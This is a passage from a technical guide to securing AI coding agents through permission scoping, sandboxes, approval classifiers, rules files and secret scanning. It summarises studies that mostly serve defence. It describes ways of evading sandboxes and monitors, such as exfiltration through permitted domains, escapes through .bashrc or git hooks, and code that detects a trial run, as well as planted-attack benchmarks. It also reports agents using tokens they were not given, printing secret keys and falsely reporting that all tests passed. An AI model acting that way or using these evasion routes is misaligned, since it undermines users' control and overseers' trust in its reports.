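A stronger objection is that narrow permissions break legitimate work. Noyan (2026) measured this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 100 test tasks from a fictional company. The baseline gave every agent all 15 available permissions. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of that access, weighted by risk. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%, but left 23% of tasks without a permission they required. The 84.4% figure overstates the benefit because it counts those wrongly removed permissions as a success.

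A more generous classifier more often grants permissions that a task doesn't need. When Noyan compared classifiers on their own, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few permissions on 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model, but gave unnecessary permissions on 42%, compared with 23%. No version met the standard Noyan had set in advance, which was to give too few permissions on less than 10% of tasks.

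These failures come from guessing permissions automatically for a wide range of tasks. If an agent does the same job every day, a person only has to get its list of permissions right once. Before enforcing the new limits, the team can log what they would have blocked and correct any mistakes. A missing permission usually makes a task fail, but an unnecessary one can go unnoticed until someone misuses it.

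Brokers break tools in other ways. Some programs ignore proxy settings, including Node.js's built-in `fetch` by default, although recent versions have an option to change this. Others check a key's format when they start and reject a placeholder, so Docker allows custom placeholders. AWS requests are signed with the secret key, so a broker that only fills in a header can't authenticate them. Temporary credentials for a limited role are a practical substitute for AWS.

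Some services don't offer narrow tokens. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. GitHub usually offers narrow tokens, but Docker's instructions for installing private npm packages from GitHub call for a classic token. That token only needs permission to read packages.

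If a token carries all of an account's rights, the team can limit it by creating a separate account for the agent and sharing only one project with that account. A broker can also allow only the few requests that the task needs. If neither is possible and the task is rare, the developer can do the step that needs the credential by hand and give the agent no credential.

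## Sandboxing the shell

After a team removes every credential the agent doesn't need, the agent can still delete files and send out whatever it can read. A sandbox limits both by blocking forbidden actions while a command runs.

A permission rule checks the text of a command before it runs, and the text of `npm test` doesn't show what the test files will do. In the experiments with poisoned repositories, the file leaked most often when agents ran the tests. A sandbox applies its limits while the tests run, so nobody has to predict what the tests will do.

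### Why the limits must cover every program

One command often starts many programs. `npm install` starts npm, which can start a package's installation script, which can start a download tool. If the limits applied only to npm, the script could do anything the user can. Codex therefore makes git, package managers and test runners inherit the limits of the command that started them, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code's sandbox works the same way.

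Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why blocking the agent's network access was hard on Windows. OpenAI's first version set environment variables that direct web traffic to a proxy (a program that forwards requests). The proxy address led nowhere, so git and package installers failed as intended, but a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. A firewall rule against `codex.exe` would not have covered the Python or git processes that Codex starts, and a rule against Python would also have blocked the user's own Python. OpenAI instead ran the agent's commands under a separate Windows account and had the firewall block that account. Setting this up requires administrator rights.

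A sandbox for shell commands may not cover other parts of the harness. In Claude Code, the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, the agent's Read tool can still open it unless a permission rule also blocks that.

### Limits on files

Most sandboxes let commands write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. This restriction would have prevented the home folder deletions described earlier, unless the developer had started the agent in the home folder. It doesn't protect uncommitted work inside the project.

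Some files inside the project need extra protection because other programs run them later. Git, for example, can run a script from `.git/hooks` at every commit. If a sandboxed command could write such a script, it would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer made a commit by hand. Zed, a code editor with its own agent, blocks all writes to `.git` for this reason. Codex also makes the whole folder read-only, so the agent needs approval to commit. Claude Code and Cursor protect the hooks and git's configuration but leave most of the folder writable, so commits work.

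Limits on reading are much looser. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor let sandboxed commands read most of the disk by default. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* notes that this includes `~/.ssh`, where SSH keys are usually stored. Users can tighten this default in all three. Since October 2026, Cursor has had a mode that asks before the agent reads outside the project. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how to hide environment files in Codex with the rule `"**/*.env" = "deny"`, though that pattern would miss a file named `.env.local`.

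Blocking a file also blocks it for the project's own software. If the shop from the payment example hides `.env` from sandboxed commands, the agent can't print the key, but a test the agent runs can't load it either. The test then needs a dummy key or a credential broker.

### Limits on the network

Codex blocks network access for commands by default. Claude Code and Cursor can allow a list of domains instead. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has no direct route to the internet, so its requests must go through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares each requested domain with the list. Programs such as `curl` and npm use the proxy automatically. A program that doesn't use it, such as most database drivers, can't connect even to a permitted domain.

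A domain list could also have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent carried it out through Railway's API. Cursor's current default list has about 100 domains and doesn't include Railway's. The agent could still have asked to run the command outside the sandbox, in which case a classifier or the user would have had to refuse.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. A command that can read an SSH key can send it anywhere if there are no network limits. Without file limits, a command can get around network limits by adding code to `.bashrc`, which will run with full network access the next time the user opens a terminal. Exceptions to the limits can create the same problem, so anyone who allows writes to another folder should check what other programs run from it.

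### Comparing the types of sandbox

The lightest sandboxes use features built into the operating system. On macOS this is Seatbelt, which applies a profile of permitted actions to a program. Linux has several tools that developers combine:

- bubblewrap starts a command with its own restricted view of the files and, if required, no network connection.
- Landlock limits which files a program and its descendants can use.
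- seccomp filters the requests a program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

According to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025), in November 2025 Codex restricted file access with Landlock and network access with seccomp. Codex has since switched to bubblewrap with seccomp.

A container or virtual machine can hold the entire harness, including its file tools and MCP servers. A container shares the computer's kernel, whereas a virtual machine has its own. Running the harness in the vendor's cloud moves the work to a different computer.

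| Type | What it isolates | What it costs | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system limits | Usually only commands and the programs they start | Little setup, but exceptions for some tools | Docker, many database connections, some command-line logins |
| Container | The whole harness, on a shared kernel | Building and updating an image | Tools and logins missing from the image |
| Virtual machine | The whole harness, on a separate kernel | More memory and setup | Personal settings and services on the developer's computer |
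| Vendor's cloud | The whole session, on another computer | A subscription, and sending the code to the vendor | Anything available only on the developer's computer or network |

Anthropic recommends a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime for sessions that skip permission checks. The runtime is a separate package, still in beta, that applies operating-system limits to all of Claude Code. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so it isn't enough for unattended work.

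Even a strongly isolated sandbox doesn't protect what the user puts inside it. Docker offers small virtual machines for agents and blocks their outgoing traffic unless a rule permits it. But Docker's *Default security posture* explains that the agent works directly on the developer's project folder, so any file it deletes disappears from the developer's computer too. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login.

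Cloud services can keep some credentials out of the agent's machine. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token and gives the sandbox a more limited credential. Codex's cloud removes configured secrets before the agent starts and keeps the agent offline by default. But the earlier setup phase has both the secrets and network access, and it installs packages, so a malicious installation script could steal the secrets before the model does anything.

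### Product defaults

Defaults change often, so this table gives the date of each vendor's documentation:

| Product | Sandbox for commands | Where commands can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 21 October 2026 | Off | Project and temporary folder, once switched on | No domains permitted at first; the user or a classifier decides on new ones |
| Codex, June 2026 | On | Project and temporary folders | Off |
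| Cursor, 24 November 2026 | On where the command supports it | Project and temporary folders | About 100 permitted domains |

According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the current default dates from 29 May 2026. Commands that can't run in Cursor's sandbox go to a classifier, which can let them run with full access.

Claude Code can run commands outside its sandbox even when the sandbox is switched on. By default, it runs commands unsandboxed if a program the sandbox requires is missing or if it is on Windows outside WSL2, the Linux subsystem. It can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox if the user approves, or if an allow rule or the permission mode permits it. The `failIfUnavailable` setting controls the first case, and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` controls the second.

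*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 harnesses as they stood at the end of August 2026. It found that Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot in VS Code always limit file paths, but that network isolation can be switched on or off in both. Anyone setting up either tool should therefore check the network setting. The Copilot agent in the Comment and Control attack is a separate product that runs on GitHub's own machines.

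The researchers confirmed 205 security mechanisms across the 40 harnesses, and 109 of them were off by default. The 205 include 30 cases of automatic approval, which is safer when off. Excluding those, 83 of 175 protections (47%) were off by default.

### A package install and a test run

Suppose the shop's developer puts these settings in Claude Code's user settings file, `~/.claude/settings.json`:

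```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"] },
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"] }
  }
}
```

The developer asks the agent to install the project's packages and run its tests:

1. The agent runs `npm ci`, which installs the exact package versions the project lists. The proxy permits the connection to `registry.npmjs.org`, and npm unpacks the packages inside the project.
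2. npm also tries to store copies in `~/.npm`, which is outside the project, so the sandbox blocks the write. The agent can run `npm ci --cache "$TMPDIR/npm"` to use the temporary folder instead.
3. One package's installation script tries to download a ready-made program from GitHub. GitHub isn't on the list, so Claude Code asks the developer whether to permit it.
4. A malicious package tries to send the environment variables to an attacker's server. This also triggers a question, and the developer refuses. The sandbox can't tell which download is legitimate, so the result depends on the developer's answer.
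5. The agent runs the tests with Jest, a popular test program. Jest may hang because Watchman, a tool it uses to track changed files, doesn't work in the sandbox. Running `jest --no-watchman` avoids this.
6. A test tries to contact the payment company, which isn't on the list either. The developer can permit the domain or, more safely, use a local stand-in.

Tests that need a database are harder to get working in the sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't connect directly to a database already running on the same computer, though it can use one that it starts itself. On macOS, a setting allows such connections, but it also lets the command reach every other local service. If the database runs in Docker, the developer has to run the Docker command outside the sandbox. The agent could then edit Docker's configuration file and gain full access through that command, so the developer should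 review each run.

A malicious script could still send stolen files out through the single permitted domain, the npm registry, which accepts uploads because developers publish packages there. The script could publish a package containing the files, using the attacker's own token. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the domain, not the encrypted contents, so it can't distinguish an upload from a download.

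The same problem affects GitHub, where anyone can create a repository to receive data. Cursor's default list includes `github.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, which covers Google's cloud storage. Both domains are useful for development, but an attacker can have an account on either service.

A company can reduce this risk with its own read-only copy of the package registry. A smaller team can install the packages first and then run the tests with the network off. During installation, `npm ci --ignore-scripts` stops packages from running their scripts, but some packages won't work without them. For its own staff, OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

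### What the protections cost in tests

Zhu, Huang and colleagues measured how well the built-in protections work and how much they interfere with legitimate tasks. They gave six harnesses 23 coding tasks, each containing a planted attack. In one task, the attack is a claim in the project's maintenance notes that the agent must empty a job queue before its repair can take effect. They ran 2,500 trials, all with the model GLM-5.2, and compared the results with each protection on and off.

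The percentages below are shares of individual checks, because one task can have several requirements and several possible harms. Each row uses different tasks, so you can't rank the protections by comparing rows.

| Setting | Successful attack checks, off | On | Passed task checks, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
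| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Automatic approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |

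Network isolation stopped nearly every attack, but it also made the agent fail at steps that needed the network. Passes on checks of those steps fell from 163 of 180 to 2, while passes on local code checks barely changed, from 437 of 480 to 436. In one of the two tasks, the agent had to install a package, and the installation triggered code that sent data to the attacker. Claude Code's network isolation blocked the package registry, which prevented both the installation and the theft.

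An allowlist containing only the registry might have let the installation run and still blocked the theft, since the data went to the attacker's collector. The results above don't show how well such an allowlist would work, but they do show that a team shouldn't turn off the network for tasks that need it and then judge the sandbox by the failures.

The effect of file limits varied widely between tools. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, an open-source harness. It stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and fell by only 2.5 percentage points in Qwen Code. In Gemini CLI and Copilot, which have no setting to turn their file limits off, the rates were 95% and 90%. The attacks used helper scripts that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted folders. Codex's setting is an operating-system sandbox, which covers such scripts, while a rule that checks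 only the agent's file tools does not. This difference may explain much of the gap.

Fewer task checks passed in untrusted projects only because Gemini CLI refused to start in them. The other four harnesses in that comparison passed every task check, but attacks still succeeded in half of the attack checks. In read-only mode, most of the task checks that no longer passed required lasting changes, which the mode is designed to prevent.

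These results come from one model in Docker containers, and some rows are based on only two tasks. They are better evidence of which operations each protection blocks than of how often a developer would face attacks.

### Fewer interruptions

A sandbox can also reduce permission prompts, because it limits the damage a command can do, so the harness can run more commands without asking. TrueFoundry, which sells infrastructure for AI systems, cites an 84% reduction in prompts from Anthropic's internal tests of Claude Code's sandbox. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show which sandbox prevents more interruptions.

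At Anthropic's rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight. The reduction will be smaller for someone whose work constantly needs new domains or tools that don't run in the sandbox. Claude Code also has a mode that keeps the sandbox on but asks about commands as usual instead of approving them automatically.

### Testing whether the sandbox is on

Sandboxes have had security flaws, so users should install updates promptly. A missing program or a wrong setting can also leave the agent with no sandbox, which users can detect by running a few harmless commands.

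First, the user creates a dummy file in an ordinary terminal and checks that the internet connection works:

```
echo planted > ~/sandbox-read-test
curl -m 10 -I https://example.com
```

The user then adds `~/sandbox-read-test` to the files that sandboxed commands can't read, and makes sure `example.com` isn't on the list of permitted domains. In Cursor, setting Read Access to Workspace blocks the file. Next, the user asks the agent to run these commands one at a time:

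```
cat ~/sandbox-read-test
touch ~/sandbox-write-test
curl -m 10 -I https://example.com
curl -m 10 -I --noproxy '*' https://example.com
```

The agent has to run these commands because those that the user types into Claude Code with the `!` prefix usually run outside the sandbox. The user should refuse any request to permit the domain or rerun a command outside the sandbox.

| Test | Expected result | If it succeeds instead |
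|---|---|---|
| Read the planted file | An access error | The read rule is missing or the sandbox is off |
| Write outside the project | An access error | The sandbox is off, or the home folder is writable |
| Contact an unlisted address | A refusal or a question to the user | The network is open or the domain list is too broad |
| Contact it without the proxy | A connection error | The network block is only advisory |

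The error must come from running the command. If the model declines to run it, the sandbox hasn't been tested. A successful read doesn't prove that the sandbox is off, because the default settings permit most reads. The user should also ask the agent to open the planted file with its file-reading tool, because that tool may follow different rules.

Some products offer a more direct check. In Cursor, `printenv CURSOR_SANDBOX` prints `seatbelt` on macOS or `native` on Linux when the command runs in the sandbox. Codex can run a test without involving the model, for example with `codex sandbox linux touch ~/sandbox-write-test`. It is worth repeating the tests after an update or settings change, and deleting the two dummy files afterwards.

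## Approval prompts, command rules and instruction files

A sandbox limits what a command can do, but it can't determine whether the user wanted the result. Some commands also have to run outside the sandbox, and someone or something has to decide which ones.

There are four common ways to decide. Suppose the agent in the payment example is about to test the key it found by sending a request to the live payment service with `curl`:

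| Method | Who decides | On what information | How it can fail here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user | The command's text and the user's own knowledge of the task | The user approves without reading |
| Allow and deny rules | The harness | The command's text | A rule blocks `curl`, but a Python script sends the same request |
| Classifier | A separate model | Usually the user's messages and the agent's actions | The model treats "fix the payment test" as permission to use the live key |
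| Instruction file | The agent | Everything in its context, including the instruction | The agent puts the task ahead of the instruction |

### Approval fatigue

The case for asking users is that only they know what they meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The command would look much the same for a colleague's job as for the user's, but the user could have immediately told whose job it was.

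Prompts work only if users read them, and users tend to stop reading after seeing too many, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's March 2026 post said users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, because most commands are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that Codex's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Testing whether people read the prompts requires showing them a command they should refuse.

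Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

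The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so a developer with a production database may read prompts more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The decline during sessions is consistent with fatigue, but people who click quickly would also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

By Anthropic's count, users avoid approval prompts altogether in a quarter of interactive sessions by starting with permission checks bypassed. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of them may just prefer a different design, but they are evidently reading the plans. Users probably give more attention to a few questions about large decisions than to dozens about single commands.

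### Allow and deny rules

Rules answer the routine questions in advance. This example, adapted from Anthropic's documentation, lets Claude Code run two kinds of command without a prompt and blocks two other actions:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run lint)", "Bash(npm run test *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(curl *)", "Read(./.env)"]
  }
}
```

Claude Code merges rules from the user, the project and the employer. An administrator can use the setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` to make it ignore all rules except the employer's.

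A command rule gives the same result every time, and anyone can check it, but good lists of rules take work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a manager at Garner Health describes a tedious cycle of maintaining lists by hand and watching Claude Code reject piped commands, which pass one program's output to another.

Many people avoid that work by writing rules that allow too much. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command starting with `python`. Saved rules can also contain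 keys, as in the settings files described earlier.

Deny rules have a different weakness, which is that they match a command's wording rather than its effect. `Bash(curl *)` blocks `curl`, but a script, a test suite or a build tool can send the same request. Allow rules have this gap too, since an agent that is allowed to run the tests can usually edit them first. The blocklist that did well in the previous section's benchmark only had to cover the commands used in that benchmark.

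Restricting access to the resource itself avoids this problem. If the sandbox can't connect to the payment company, or the agent's database account can't delete the customers' table, it doesn't matter which program tries. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff, for example, blocks the text-sharing site `pastebin.com` rather than particular commands that might contact it. Text rules are still useful against ordinary mistakes, since an agent that isn't trying to get around a rule will usually write the command in its standard form.

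### CARE

A checker can also analyse a command instead of comparing it with a list. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe one that works in four steps:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, which undoes simple disguises such as encoded text.
2. It calculates four risk scores, for the type of action, the files involved, any match with 139 known risky patterns, and the command's structure.
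3. It adds the scores with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. It allows the command if the total is below 0.15 and blocks it if the total is 0.35 or more.
4. For a total in between, it blocks the command if any one sign of danger is strong enough. Otherwise it asks a language model.

One test command set a script to run when the shell exits, a technique attackers use to keep access to a machine. It scored 0.6 for the type of action and zero for everything else. The total was 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so CARE passed the command to the language model, which blocked it.

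On 549 test commands, CARE blocked 167 of the 220 dangerous ones (75.9%) and 3 of the 329 safe ones (0.9%). It took an average of 2.3 milliseconds per command because it used the language model only 23 times. In the version without the language model, lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection to 96.8%, but CARE also blocked 23.1% of the safe commands.

CARE did worse on less familiar commands. In three other collections, it blocked 8% to 13% of the safe commands. The researchers also had a model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a container. Without a checker, 74.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 52.5% with CARE and 37.3% with CARE's language model switched off. The language model let through some commands that the fixed rules had flagged, perhaps because the same model wrote the attacks.

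CARE receives the command and some information about file paths, but not the user's request, so it can't distinguish a deletion the user asked for from one the agent chose on its own.

### Classifiers that receive the user's request

Claude Code's auto mode takes the user's request into account when deciding whether to allow an action. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. The agent can normally read files, and edit those inside the project, without approval. Shell commands and most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action, or command output, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

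The classifier first makes a fast pass that flags anything doubtful, then a slower pass that reasons about the flagged actions. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one of Anthropic's examples of what the classifier should block, an agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. The PocketOS deletion began in a similar way.

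Users can add rules in ordinary language to their own settings file:

```
{
  "autoMode": {
    "classifyAllShell": true,
    "hard_deny": ["$defaults", "Never contact api.payments.example"]
  }
}
```

Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to run any code, but commands that match narrower rules still skip the classifier. Setting `classifyAllShell` to true sends those commands to the classifier too. The `hard_deny` list is for actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. A model still has to recognise these actions, so the rules are less certain than a sandbox block.

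In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed nine (17%) of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

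*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much worse result in April, using deliberately vague requests that made the goal clear but not the exact target, extent or risk. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. Among the other 160, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. An approval prompt is also most useful when a request is vague, because the user can supply the missing detail.

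Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a git upload is going to a public repository. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded these sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who use manual approval.

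Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley says in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher got past auto mode in small tests later that month.

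OpenAI's equivalent for Codex applies only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox. A separate agent then answers in the user's place. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews the request but doesn't widen the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three it asked the user, who would otherwise have had to answer all 720 requests.

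In tests with invented cases, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far. It blocked 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out, but the rate was 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

### When the same command has different effects

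Even someone who reads a command carefully can lack the information to judge it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the project. A file called the Makefile determines what gets deleted, so the same command can remove only the build folder in one project but the source code and git history in another.

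The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a safe twin that had the same request and command and differed only in the code the command ran. With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 69.6% under CARE and 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode, although the auto mode test used an OpenAI model as the classifier. A stricter approver that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

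Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command there with the network off, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. In another test, the agent ran `check-deps.py`, a script that was supposed to check the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read `.env` and tried to connect to the internet, and the model blocked it.

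A snapshot can't bring back data that has already left the machine, so the method depends on the network limits. An attacker could also write a program that detects the trial run and does nothing harmful until it is over. Neither of the researchers' benchmarks includes such an attacker.

### From a miss rate to expected misses

A miss rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands will get through unless one also knows how many the agent attempts. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with CARE's rates, assuming that 1% of commands are dangerous:

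```
10,000 commands × 1%      = 100 dangerous commands
100 dangerous   × 24.1%   = 24 missed
9,900 safe      × 0.91%   = 90 blocked by mistake
```

The 1% is an assumption chosen for illustration. If only 0.1% of commands were dangerous, CARE would catch about 8 dangerous commands and miss about 2, but it would still block 91 safe ones. A user would see about 12 false alarms for each dangerous command caught, which could cause a new kind of fatigue.

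The same sum works for the other miss rates:

| Test | Miss rate | Misses per 10,000 if 1% are dangerous | If 0.1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's reviewer, invented overeager actions | 9.7% | 10 | 1 |
| Auto mode, 52 real actions | 17% | 17 | 2 |
| CARE, main test | 24.1% | 24 | 2 |
| Auto mode, vague requests | 81.0% | 81 | 8 |
| Paid testers answering prompts | 86.4% | 86 | 9 |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because each test used different dangerous actions. Even auto mode's two rates differ almost fivefold. The calculations also assume that the test rates hold in real work and, except in the row for vague requests, that every dangerous action reaches the approver. The second assumption is false for Codex, whose reviewer received only about 7% of actions in OpenAI's example. A miss doesn't always cause lasting damage, because the sandbox may block the command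 or a backup may reverse its effects.

### A rules file tested against a gate

Developers often write instructions for the agent in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness adds to the context. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls such instructions advisory, unlike permission rules, which the harness enforces. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested the effect of such instructions.

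In October 2026, Dhuri gave four agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) programming tasks in small repositories, with permission prompts off. The agents did the tasks with a 278-word file of rules, such as keeping secrets out of code and logs and doing exactly what each task asked. They also did the same tasks with no file and with a neutral file of similar length that had no checkable rules. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the run.

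Three of the agents (all but Gemini CLI) also faced four temptations:

- A service refuses a request, and the documentation mentions an old route marked "do not use".
- The agent's token doesn't work, but a more powerful one is in a file that the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes a destructive shortcut.
- Something the agent reads tells it to send its token to another address.
- A file recommends an unknown package for a job that Python can do without one.

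Each temptation had 15 runs with the rules file, 15 with no file and 15 with the neutral file. For these runs, the rules file also contained one rule about the temptation being tested. The first three temptations involved a mock service on the same machine. Dhuri placed a filter, called a gate, in front of the service. The gate compared each request with a fixed list, then blocked and logged the forbidden ones. It contained no model, so an agent's arguments could not change what it blocked.

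Agents tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 of its forbidden requests.

These numbers can't show whether the file prevents crossings. Dhuri had meant to repeat the runs without the gate, but an error in the run script left it on whenever the agents had the rules file or no file. The gate was off only in the 45 runs with the neutral file, and in 7 of them the same kinds of request reached the service. Each condition also had only 15 runs, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had required for any verdict.

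One result does suggest that the rules file influenced an agent. OpenCode found a powerful token and used it in all 5 runs without a file and in 4 of 5 with the neutral file. The rules file prohibited using any credential that the agent hadn't been given for the task. With that file, OpenCode tried to use the token in only 1 of 5 runs, and the gate blocked the request. But this is five runs of one agent, on one of many measures in the study, so the effect needs a larger test.

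The file also lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests of its code from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. One rule in the file required certain requests to carry an idempotency key, an identifier that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex CLI applied this rule to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, despite the instruction to do exactly what each task asked. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

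Dhuri's setup also exposed real secrets. The test program had left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment. In one run with the neutral file, OpenCode listed its environment variables and printed all four keys. Dhuri later revoked them.

The gate worked because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance. Instructions are more useful when nobody can write such a list, for example to tell an agent to stop and ask when a login fails. If a single violation would be serious, the team should also enforce the rule, in this case by removing the powerful token. Before adopting a rules file, the team can run a few typical tasks with and without it and check the resulting code with tests the agent can't read. Codex CLI's own tests all passed, so a team that relied on the agent's tests might miss a similar problem.

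## Secret scanning and revocation

In Dhuri's experiment, four real API keys ended up in an agent's output, and Dhuri had to revoke them. Any of the defences described so far can fail in a similar way, so a team also needs to detect leaked secrets and revoke them. Scanners help with detection, but only a secret's owner or the service that issued it can revoke it.

### How a scanner recognises a secret

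A scanner can combine four kinds of evidence:

- Known patterns. Many services give their keys a fixed prefix and length. A rule such as `pay_live_[A-Z0-9_]{12}` would find the key from the payment example.
- Randomness. Generated keys look random, so a scanner can measure a string's entropy, which is higher when the string repeats fewer characters. The common default `supersecretkey` scores 2.95 bits per character, against 3.81 for 14 characters with no repeats. An entropy check may therefore miss it, while flagging harmless random strings such as file checksums.
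- Surrounding text. A variable named `password` makes a string more suspicious, and the word "example" makes it less so.
- A live test. The scanner sends the key to its service in a harmless request and sees whether the service accepts it.

Pattern-based scanners can miss a key because of the character that follows it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) ran three scanners on generated keys placed in different kinds of code. Gitleaks 8.21.2, a popular open-source scanner, found an AWS key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but missed it in `f(AKIA...)`. Many of its rules end with a short list of characters that may follow a key, and the list doesn't include commas, closing brackets or `&`. This affected six of the nine key types that Gitleaks detected. Gitleaks would also miss these keys in a web address when they are followed by `&`.

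The list also lacks a backslash. Claude Code stores its transcripts as JSON, which writes a line break as `\n`, so that version of Gitleaks would probably miss many keys at the end of a line of command output. A team can check its own version by planting a dummy key of the right format in a transcript and scanning it.

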